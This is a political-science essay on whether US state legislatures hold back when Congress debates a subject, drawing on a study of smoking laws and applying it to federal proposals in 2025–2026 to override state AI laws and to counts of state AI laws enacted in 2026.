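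Better evidence would come from comparing development bills with use bills before and after the publication of a federal bill that threatens only development bills. If state laws prompted the federal bill, development bills should already have been growing unusually fast. If the federal bill then changed what states did, growth in development bills should speed up or slow down relative to use bills after its publication. Both could be true, and the researcher would also have to allow for the chance that lawmaking on an unusually busy subject would have slowed anyway.

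The wording of bills can also suggest which level of government influenced the other. If several states adopt an unusual definition that first appeared in a federal draft, they probably took it from there. If a federal bill overrides a duty that only one state imposes, its drafters were probably responding to that state. Lobbying records could then show whether companies began asking Congress to intervene before or after the state passed its law.

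## Which American states defer to Congress: statistical evidence

McCann and colleagues designed their study of smoking laws to detect opposite state responses to Congress, which a national average can hide. They found that after a busy year in Congress, legislatures with low pay, short sessions and few staff were less likely to restrict smoking in restaurants, while well-resourced legislatures were more likely to.

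### How the smoking study worked

Smoking suited the test because Congress debated it often between 1975 and 2000 but passed few laws on it. States were free to act, and 40 restricted smoking in government buildings and 32 in restaurants. McCann and colleagues analysed the two kinds of law separately, partly because restaurant limits were more controversial.

The researchers tested the intergovernmental deference hypothesis, that states hold back while Congress is discussing a subject, against the increased attention hypothesis, that states pass more laws at such times because legislators can learn from the debate. They can learn what their options are, that voters care about the subject and that action may be popular.

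The researchers expected the balance between the two to depend on legislative professionalism, which combines legislators' pay, session length and staff size. They measured it with an index by the political scientist Peverill Squire, which compares each state legislature with Congress. A legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1. Scores averaged 0.204 and ranged from 0.027 for New Hampshire in 2003 to 0.659 for New York in 1986.

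A professional legislature has more room on its agenda for new subjects. Its members are also more likely to seek higher office, so they have a reason to take up issues that are prominent in Washington. Members of a part-time legislature may respond to a debate in Washington by working on something else. McCann and colleagues acknowledged that the reverse was also possible, because a legislature with few staff might depend on Congress for ideas that a professional one could develop itself.

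To measure activity in Congress, the researchers searched for bills and hearings that mentioned tobacco. They found 1,292, counting each day of a hearing separately, and kept the 501 that dealt with health: 98 hearing days, 287 House bills and 116 Senate bills. They rescaled each of the three yearly counts to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1 before adding them together, so that the House bills would not outweigh the hearings. The index ran from −2.15 in 1980 to 4.03 in 1997. One extra four-day hearing, or four extra Senate bills, raises it by about one unit.

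They then used event history analysis, a method for estimating what makes an event more likely to happen at a particular time. Each observation is one state in one year. A state that first restricted smoking in restaurants in 1985 has a 0 for every earlier year and a 1 for 1985, and then leaves the data. There were 678 observations for government buildings and 807 for restaurants. The restaurant total is higher because fewer states passed restaurant laws, so more stayed in the data. They used a logit model to estimate how federal activity changed a state's odds of passing a law, after accounting for factors such as smoking rates, tobacco farming, party control and neighbouring states' laws.

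The model includes federal activity from both the previous year and the current year. The previous year's figure tests the two hypotheses, because states need time to pass laws in response to Congress. The current year's figure accounts for events, such as new medical findings, that might prompt Congress and the states to act at the same time. The model can separate the effects of the two figures because federal activity in one year was only weakly correlated with activity in the next (0.09).

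### What happened after a busy year in Congress

Across all states, the study found no significant effect. A one-unit rise in federal activity lowered the estimated odds of a restaurant law the next year by 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19% lower to 19% higher. For laws on government buildings, the estimated odds were 12% higher, with an interval from 7% lower to 35% higher. These intervals leave room for a moderate average effect.

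The estimates differed much more once the model allowed the effect to vary with professionalism. They are in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 0.25. A logit model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds, and for restaurant laws a one-unit rise in federal activity changed the next year's log-odds by

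−0.311 + 1.276 × professionalism.

At the mean score, the change in log-odds is −0.311 + 1.276 × 0.204 = −0.051. The odds are therefore multiplied by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of −0.051, which is 0.95, so they fall by 5%.

| Professionalism score | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.311 | 0.73 | −27% |
| 0.204 (mean) | −0.051 | 0.95 | −5% |
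| 0.5 | +0.327 | 1.39 | +39% |

McCann and colleagues round the first figure to 30% and apply it to states with scores near zero, such as New Hampshire, North Dakota, South Dakota and New Mexico. The estimate is negative below a score of about 0.24, a little above the mean, and turns positive above it. For states with mid-range scores, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The changes in the number of laws are smaller than these percentages suggest. In an average year, a state without a restaurant law had a 3.8% chance of passing one. A 27% fall in the odds lowers that chance to 2.8%, and a 39% rise raises it to 5.2%. The fall amounts to one fewer law for every hundred years in which a state could have passed one, although the effect would be greater after a year in which federal activity rose by several units.

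For government buildings, the equivalent formula is −0.098 + 0.995 × professionalism. At a score of 0.5, the odds rise by 49%, which matches the study's figure of about 50% for highly professional legislatures. At a score of 0, they fall by 9%, but that estimate can't be distinguished from no effect. Only the restaurant laws therefore provide evidence of deference. McCann and colleagues suggest that legislators with few resources were more willing to leave restaurants to Congress because restaurant limits caused more conflict. This is plausible, but they proposed it after finding the difference, so it needs to be tested separately.

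States of all kinds were more likely to pass a restaurant law in the same year that federal activity rose, with odds about 38% higher for each unit. Lawmaking therefore didn't necessarily fall when Congress was busy, even in the least professional states. If activity rises by one unit and stays there for two years, the same-year increase and the delayed decrease almost exactly cancel out for a state with a score of zero. McCann and colleagues interpret the same-year increase as Congress and the states responding to the same public concern. If they are right, part-time legislatures passed about as many laws as in quieter times, but fewer than that concern would otherwise have produced.

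Lobbying made a similar difference. The researchers measured the share of each state's lobbyists who worked for health organisations, which averaged about 8%. Where the share was around 20%, a one-unit rise in federal activity increased the odds of either kind of law the next year by roughly 30% to 40%. States with few health lobbyists mostly did not respond, though there were weak signs of deference on restaurant laws. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, a summary by the researchers, goes further than these results by saying that federal debate made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms. It does not mention that the evidence comes only from restaurant laws.

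### Weaknesses of the smoking study

The study can't show why legislators held back. McCann and colleagues list learning, imitation and adapting in advance to an expected federal law as possible reasons for states' responses. A fall in state laws would count as suppression only if the last of these caused it. A legislator who learned from a hearing that smoking limits were unpopular might drop a bill without expecting Congress to act.

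The researchers think the most plausible rival explanation is that Congress and the states were reacting to the same events, with the states reacting more slowly. This is a bigger problem for the attention effect than for deference. A slow reaction to the previous year's medical news would explain why professional legislatures were more likely to pass a law after a busy year in Congress, but not why part-time legislatures were less likely to.

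Chance is a more serious concern for both findings. In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, a review of 25 years of research on how policies spread, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) point out that event history studies of a single policy often have hundreds of observations but only two or three dozen adoptions. The restaurant analysis is close to that range. The federal index also has one value per year for all states, so the 807 observations contain only about 25 different levels of federal activity. A few unusual years could have strongly influenced the results.

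The findings barely changed when the researchers left out the five most professional legislatures, one at a time or all together, or when they used legislators' pay in place of the full index. The researchers found no effect from whether the party balance in a state matched the balance in Washington. Miras and Rouse found such an effect on state policy as a whole, but only from the mid-1990s, near the end of the smoking study's period.

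The one-year lag may also miss slower responses. According to Lowery and colleagues, states took up health care gradually over several years after President Clinton's plan failed in 1994, as it became clear that the federal government had given up on the subject. If part-time legislatures deferred on smoking and acted three or four years later, the study would have recorded their deferral but not their later action.

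### Evidence from other subjects

Most other studies found that federal debate increases state activity, but they usually looked at an earlier stage of lawmaking. *Vertical Diffusion and the Policy-Making Process* (Karch 2012) examined when state legislators introduced bills on embryonic stem cell research between 1999 and 2008. President Bush's televised address on the subject and the debate over the federal Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act made a state's legislators more likely to introduce such a bill in a given year, and also seemed to increase the number of bills.

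A legislator can introduce a bill with little effort and win publicity even if it goes no further. Passing a bill takes committee time and may anger an important employer, so deference to Congress is more likely to affect passage than introduction. A state could therefore respond to a debate in Congress by introducing more bills and passing fewer.

Pacheco and Boushey (2014), in *Public Health and Agenda Setting*, also studied attention rather than new laws. They collected state bills on tobacco and vaccines from 1990 to 2010, including 20,671 on tobacco, according to the *Supplemental Text to "Free Riders or Competitive Races?"*. National attention to the two subjects increased state attention, but governors and neighbouring states had more influence. McCann and colleagues note that congressional hearings on tobacco had no direct effect on the number of state bills in this study, which agrees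 with their own finding of no average effect.

The two studies' findings on lobbying differ. Pacheco and Boushey found no evidence that interest groups affected how much attention states paid to tobacco or vaccines, even though both studies used the same 1990s data on lobbyists. Lobbyists may matter more for getting a bill passed than for getting it introduced. It is also possible that the lobbying result in the smoking study reflects something else about those states.

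Earlier research on smoking laws gives the professionalism result some independent support. Shipan and Volden (2006) studied whether city smoking restrictions made states more likely to pass their own. They found that the effect depended on state politics, and that more professional legislatures built on local laws more often. Such legislatures therefore seem better at using ideas from other governments, whether Congress or a city council.

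Influence can also run from states to Congress and back. In a 2007 book, Karch described a "percolation effect", in which a few states try a policy, national politicians take up the debate and most other states then follow. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the book found national influence explained the spread of five health and welfare policies better than influence between states did. The smoking study begins at the second step, when the debate reaches Congress, so some of what it attributes to Congress may have started with the pioneering states, whose laws prompted the federal debate and also gave other states a model to copy.

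Online sales taxes are a clear case of states influencing Congress. Supporters of taxing online sales, frustrated by slow progress in Washington, used increasingly aggressive state measures to force Congress to respond. Karch and Rosenthal (2016), in *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce*, found that these measures affected the options members of Congress considered, the arguments they made and, less consistently, which bills they sponsored. The influence faded in the later stages of the legislative process. Lowery and colleagues' counts of hearings would not have picked up these changes.

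The newest large study, *Bottom Up? Top Down?* by Casas, Stuhler, Payson and colleagues (2026), used machine learning to sort more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 by subject, then tested whose attention shifted first. State legislators tended to take up subjects after members of Congress did. They also followed the public in their own states and, to a lesser degree, regional media. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from CSMaP, the researchers' institute at New York University, reports that neither President Trump nor President Biden substantially affected the subjects state legislators discussed. These findings support the first step of the attention effect, but a legislator can post about a subject without ever voting on it.

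### Applying the findings to AI

AI meets most of the conditions under which McCann and colleagues expect results similar to those for smoking laws. Congress discusses AI but passes few laws on it, states pass many, and people disagree about what the laws should require and what they would achieve. AI laws also resemble smoking limits in restaurants more than those in government buildings, since they impose duties on private companies and provoke more opposition. If the smoking results applied unchanged to AI, part-time legislatures would hold back on AI laws while professional ones would speed up.

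That is unlikely to hold exactly, because most of the smoking bills in Congress did not threaten to void state laws. A 1975 bill would have raised the federal cigarette tax, for example, and a 1987 bill would have limited smoking in federal buildings. A state could restrict smoking in restaurants with little risk that either bill would undo its work, so the chance of displacement in the model of acting or waiting would have been close to zero. Legislators who deferred on smoking probably thought a state law was unnecessary, while those who defer on AI may also think Congress would void it.

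That extra reason to wait should apply to professional legislatures too. They sped up on smoking but might slow down on AI, unless the chance to influence Congress or win an exemption outweighs the risk of displacement. The smoking study is therefore not enough to predict whether they will speed up or slow down. It gives firmer grounds for expecting part-time legislatures to defer, since they already tended to defer on smoking and the threat of displacement gives them another reason to do so.

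State legislators may also draw different conclusions from the two kinds of federal bill. Several of the smoking bills aimed to tighten rules, as the state laws did, so a busy year in Congress suggested that such rules had support, whereas a bill to ban state AI laws is a sign that those laws have powerful opponents. Counting all AI bills in Congress equally, as the smoking index did with tobacco bills, would mix bills that encourage state action with bills meant to stop it.

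States can preempt city laws much as Congress can preempt state laws, so research on American cities gives some idea of how officials respond when a higher government might override them. *Local Public Health Policymakers' Views on State Preemption* reports a 2018 survey in which 72% of local health officials and 60% of mayors said they had abandoned or delayed local policies when faced with preemption. Only about three in ten of those contacted replied, and officials frustrated by preemption may have been more likely to reply. "Faced with preemption" could also cover state laws already in force, and obeying those is different from holding back because a law is expected.

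*The Influence of Threatened State Preemption on City Council Voting*, a thesis, tested the effect of the threat alone in a survey experiment with elected city officials. Officials who perceived a threat of state preemption were not significantly less willing to support a proposed city broadband service. However, their answers were not binding, and a real council would also have to consider the money it might lose.

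Party loyalty may explain part of the difference between these results. *Concede or Resist?* reports two survey experiments with more than 1,000 local officials, who opposed preemption much more when the other party ran the state government. They were also more willing to resist it, for example by suing or refusing to comply. If state legislators behave the same way, a Republican proposal to override state AI laws would discourage Republican legislatures more than Democratic ones, whatever their level of professionalism.

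Federal money could influence states more than federal debate does. Matthews and Boehmke describe a 2004 study by Allen, Pettus and Haider-Markel, which found that ambiguous federal signals can influence states but clear incentives influence them more. A threat to withhold broadband grants is closer to a clear incentive than a congressional hearing, although it is less clear if officials don't specify which states would lose money.

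It is hard to separate the effects of legislative professionalism, party control and need for broadband grants by comparing California with North Dakota. California has a professional legislature, Democratic leaders and less need for the grants, all of which make it more likely to legislate without waiting for Congress. States where party and professionalism predict different behavior would be more informative. New Mexico had Democratic leaders in 2025 but has one of the least professional legislatures, so it should be cautious if professionalism matters most and active if party does. Ohio has Republican leaders and a nearly full-time legislature, so the predictions are reversed.

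Professionalism may also be a poor measure of a state's ability to deal with AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states where legislation or an executive order had assigned a committee to study AI, and cites research that found states with such committees more likely to pass consumer protection laws. A committee could give a part-time legislature some of the expertise it lacks. But a state that already wants to regulate AI is more likely to set one up, so the committees may not have caused the laws.

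A direct test for AI could analyze several kinds of law together, such as incident reporting and limits on children's chatbots, treating each as a separate event. Matthews and Boehmke explain that pooling policies this way makes small effects easier to detect, but the simplest version assumes that every policy spreads in the same way. That assumption would be wrong if Congress threatened incident-reporting laws but exempted laws on children's chatbots. The researcher would need to let the effect of federal activity differ between the two, which would also show whether states held back more on the threatened laws. Even then, a national threat that began in 2025 gives only two years of data by the end of 2026, compared with about 25 for smoking.

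## Federal proposals to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress and the Trump administration tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. Some proposals would have displaced those laws, while others could only make it costly for a state to have them. Congress had enacted none of the proposals by early December 2026, but several looked likely enough at the time to affect what a state legislator would expect.

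### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on May 13, 2025, as Senator Maria Cantwell recounts in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Republicans had put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. They held 53 Senate seats, so they didn't need any Democratic votes. The House passed the bill later in May.

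Opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the definition of an AI system covered "nearly everything a modern computer can do", and that a clause meant to preserve some state laws would not preserve any. They concluded that AI companies would escape all accountability under state law. Bullock makes a narrower claim, that the ban would have displaced nearly all state law aimed at AI. This is easier to defend because it assumes less about how courts would have interpreted the clause.

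Senate rules restrict reconciliation bills to provisions that change federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws changes neither. On June 5, Senate Republicans published a version that made the moratorium a condition of receiving BEAD money. Under this version, a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money, so the proposal had changed from overriding state laws to penalizing states that enforced them.

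Senators disagreed about the size of the penalty. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the bill put all of BEAD's $42.45 billion at risk, though it added only $500 million, or 1.2%, to the programme. She said the Commerce Department could take back money it had already committed to a state and return it with the new condition attached. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the committee, said the condition would apply only to the new money. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, agreed with Cantwell.

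The dispute mattered legally as well as financially. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme. On Cantwell's reading, states could have made a similar argument about BEAD, though a weaker one, because Medicaid makes up a far larger share of state budgets.

After further criticism, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. She then turned against it, arguing that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

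The moratorium had looked more likely to pass in June than that margin suggests. The House had passed it, and the chair of the responsible Senate committee was promoting it. Opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans defeated it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, senators who had been willing to accept it had little reason to vote for it.

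### The defence bill

Supporters tried again in September 2025, when a House member introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which would have imposed a temporary moratorium on certain state laws restricting AI models and systems in interstate commerce. The bill had little chance of passing by itself, but in November House Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

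Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a ban inside it would not have needed a separate majority. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least some Democrats would have had to accept the ban. Because the leaders were still negotiating the wording, state legislators couldn't tell which laws were at risk or for how long. Negotiators left the ban out of the final text in early December.

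### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Because an executive order cannot displace state law, the order relied on lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agency action. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, presents these measures as temporary until a national standard exists.

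The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggested two main legal arguments. One is that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. The other is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. The Supreme Court weakened the second argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

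The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include at least those laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The hypothetical 72-hour rule could have fallen into the second group. Two House Republicans wrote to the department to suggest laws for the list, citing the laws' effects on interstate commerce and constitutional rights (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy Send Letter*).

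Being on the list would not make a law invalid. The Justice Department would first have to sue and persuade a court to block the law, which could take months or years (the law firm Baker Botts's *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*). Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected more broadly that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

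Under the order, the bill that the White House was to propose to Congress could not seek to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on AI data centres, or rules on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions did not limit the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the grant conditions. The White House's statement that it would not target child-safety laws was therefore a political promise that went further than the order's text.

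### The threat to broadband money

BEAD mainly funds internet connections in places that lack good ones, which the programme calls deployment. If a state completes deployment for less than its share of the money, it can spend the rest, called non-deployment funds, on related purposes such as helping people get online. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the rules to favour cheaper connections. As a result, non-deployment funds grew to over $20 billion, almost half of the programme, according to POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*.

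The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That limit matters because an agency can impose only conditions that Congress has authorised, and the act that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws. The Supreme Court has also said that a condition should relate to the purpose of the grant. To show such a connection, the order required the department to explain how differing state AI laws threatened broadband construction and the AI services that depend on fast networks.

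A second threat covered other discretionary federal grants. The order told agencies to consider making these grants conditional on states not enacting AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. The law would then remain on the books but have no effect, as under the moratorium, and Congress would not have to vote.

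Most of the work fell behind schedule. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on January 9, 2026 (Jung, Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). On March 6, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, postponed guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). The Commerce Department's list was also overdue in late April (Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026)). That held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national reporting standard for AI under the order within 90 days of the list's publication.

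States without AI laws also had to wait for the money. In December 2025, about 160 state legislators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to release it, Telecompetitor reported. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers (2026), made a similar request in April 2026 for the state's share, which was over $300 million. NTIA's head promised guidance "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

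In September, the NTIA opened applications for new broadband grants for places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). But at the end of the month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The delays gave states reason to doubt that the administration would carry out its threat, but they also prolonged the uncertainty, because a state could not find out whether a particular bill would cost it any money. Dropping a bill also did not bring the money any sooner.

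### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for Congress, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

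The recommendation could not itself override state laws, so its importance depended on whether Congress would turn it into a bill that could pass. Axios expected congressional Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that Democrats would support. State legislators therefore had a deadline of the end of 2026 but no agreed federal text.

Blackburn's draft combined federal rules with preemption of only the state laws that conflicted with them, unlike the moratorium that the senator had helped to defeat. This fits Blackburn's earlier argument that Congress should provide protections before it takes away those of the states. The draft still posed a difficulty for states, because a court would have to decide, law by law, what counted as a conflict.

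### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan agreed because of the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

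The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have required large developers to write and follow safety plans before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). Because it regulated developers directly, it avoided the main constitutional objection to the moratorium, which was that Congress may not forbid states to legislate without regulating private companies itself.

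The draft had better prospects than the White House framework because it had a full text and three sponsors from each party. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

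A three-year override gives states less reason to wait than a permanent one. Suppose again that a law costs 5 and brings 2 a year, and that Congress has a 0.6 chance of overriding it in a year's time. If the override is permanent, the expected waste is 3 (0.6 × 5), which is more than the 2 gained in the first year, so the state waits. If the override lasts three years and has an even chance of becoming permanent afterwards, the state may be able to enforce its law again without passing it again. The expected waste then falls to 1.5 (0.6 × 0.5 × 5), so the state acts.

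### The FTC's proposed statement

The executive order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceiving consumers, to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, more than three months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI.

The argument is a form of conflict preemption. A state law might require a company to change an accurate answer because the answer disadvantages a protected group. If giving customers the changed answer counts as deception under federal law, the company cannot obey both laws. The FTC's draft described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then Colorado had replaced that Act with a narrower law.

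EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is not a binding regulation, so a court would have to decide for itself whether a state law conflicts with federal law. The state law would have to require something that amounts to deception, and most AI laws, including the 72-hour rule, don't. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and even a final version would threaten far fewer state laws than the bills in Congress would.

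### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. It would regulate the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for companies that spend more on AI. The largest companies would have to hire independent organisations to assess their safety measures. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

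Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, independent audits of how developers handle those risks, and reporting of safety incidents. The override covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but section 9 has no expiry date.

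The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly override the 72-hour rule, because it explicitly covers incidents such as losing control of a model already in use. Under the June draft, the outcome might have depended on whether an incident happened during training or after release.

The word "new" could refer to duties that states create after the federal act passes, which would spare existing laws, or to any duty beyond those in federal law. The second reading fits better with the ban on both adopting and enforcing state laws. It also matches the sponsors' explanation in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists frontier-safety measures in California, New York and Illinois as targets. If courts chose the first reading, a state would gain by passing its law before Congress acted.

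Section 9 could also prevent states from requiring smaller developers to report incidents, even though federal law would not require them to. The federal duties apply only to developers of models above the computing threshold, but the section defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A court might limit the override to frontier models because the section's headings refer to "frontier AI", but the definition contains no such limit.

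Four savings clauses protect other state laws:

- laws of general application that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how people and companies use or deploy AI, provided they impose no substantive duties on how developers build, test or release models;
- laws that protect children from harms arising from the use of AI;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The first clause would preserve the alternative version of the 72-hour rule, a duty on every company to report dangerous accidents. The second offers less protection than it may seem to, because a company that both builds and deploys a model still counts as a developer. In return for the powers states lost, their attorneys general could choose to receive federal safety reports and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

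LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on July 23, with no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had left committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect quick action.

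### After the midterms

On November 19, 2026, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan called for the bill to use "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal act. Under that approach, the 72-hour rule could remain in force, and states would have much less reason to delay ambitious bills.

A federal floor could still lead to disputes, as Broadband Breakfast noted when it asked who would decide whether a state law was more protective. Suppose a state requires reports within 72 hours but only when someone has died, while federal law allows 15 days but covers many more incidents. A court might let the state keep its deadline for fatal incidents and apply the federal rule to the rest, but the act would need to make that clear.

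Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to Smith. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any new bill will also have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The president may therefore not be satisfied with a bill that allows stricter state laws, and House Democrats may not accept one that forbids them. Until January, Republicans could try to attach such a ban to an end-of-year bill.

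### When states had reason to expect displacement

The table separates the chance that Congress would override a state's AI law from the threat of a penalty for having one. The ratings are judgements based on each proposal's support at the time and whether it had a text and a realistic route to passage.

| Period | Main federal proposal | Reason to expect displacement | Threat of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
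| May 13 to July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Strong | Loss of BEAD money, in the Senate version from June 5 |
| July to October 2025 | Separate moratorium bill in the House | Weak | None in force |
| November to early December 2025 | Ban in the defence bill | Moderate, but with unclear terms | None in force |
| December 11, 2025 to June 3, 2026 | Executive order, then White House framework | Weak | Lawsuits and loss of grants |
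| June 4 to October 2026 | Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | Moderate for laws on frontier developers, weak for others | Lawsuits and loss of grants |
| November and December 2026 | FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | Weak, especially for strict laws | Lawsuits and loss of grants |

In May and June 2025, even a small chance of displacement could justify a short wait. The Senate vote came seven weeks after the House committee approved the moratorium. If a law imposes an upfront burden of 5 units and brings 2 units of benefit a year, seven weeks of benefits are worth about 0.27 units, so waiting for the vote is worthwhile if the chance of displacement is above roughly 5%. But a legislature about to end its session had to pass its bill or lose a year of benefits, which raises the threshold several times over. Even so, displacement may have looked likely enough in early June to justify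 waiting, but not after the Senate vote.

Most state legislatures did their main work of 2026 between January and May. During those months, states faced the executive order's threats, but Congress had no widely supported bill to override their laws. The White House's call for a federal law by the end of the year could have persuaded some legislators that one was coming, especially Republicans who trusted the president to get it passed. For most legislators, though, passing an AI law was more likely to lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a grant than to a federal override. If a state dropped an AI bill that spring, a federal threat is therefore a more plausible explanation than an expected federal law, unless specific evidence shows that its legislators thought Congress would act.

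## Did states pass fewer AI laws in 2026?

States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, takes these figures from a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy and suggests that federal pressure may have limited how many states legislated. Several legislatures did not meet in 2026, which explains much of the mid-year drop. The center publishes full-year totals each December but had not released its 2026 total by the start of that month.

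### Legislatures that did not meet

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes. They could pass AI laws in the spring of 2025 but not in the spring of 2026, whatever they expected from Congress.

Texas and Nevada passed AI laws in 2025. Montana and North Dakota probably did too, since 46 states had done so by the end of that year. Among the other 46 states, the number with a new AI law by July 1 fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. If neither Montana nor North Dakota had acted, the 2025 figure would be 37. The lack of 2026 sessions in these four states therefore accounts for between two and four of the ten states in the overall drop.

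The four states account for more of the fall in laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes five AI laws from Texas and two from Nevada, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in mental health care. If the New York University count includes all seven, the total for the other states fell from at most 114 to 109. The difference is probably smaller, because MultiState left out most laws that don't bind private companies. Five more laws from the four states in the 2025 count would eliminate it.

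Some legislatures that did meet had less time. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues warned that shorter sessions in states such as North Carolina and Oregon, along with the midterm campaign, could slow lawmaking in 2026. New Mexico's session in even-numbered years lasts no more than 30 days, and legislators can consider little beyond the budget and whatever the governor puts before them (Niparko, *AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). If New Mexico passed few AI laws in 2026, that would therefore be weak evidence on whether party or legislative professionalism matters more, even though the state had looked like a useful test of that question.

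A comparison with 2024, another even-numbered year, avoids most of these problems. States passed more AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024, when the center counted 107 in 41 states. But fewer states may enact one in 2026. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on July 1, only ten still had a legislature in session, so at most 39 states could have one by the end of the year, unless a governor signed a bill left over from a finished session or called a special session. AI lawmaking does seem to have become concentrated in fewer states, but the legislative calendar makes the change look larger than it is.

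### Late laws and needs already met

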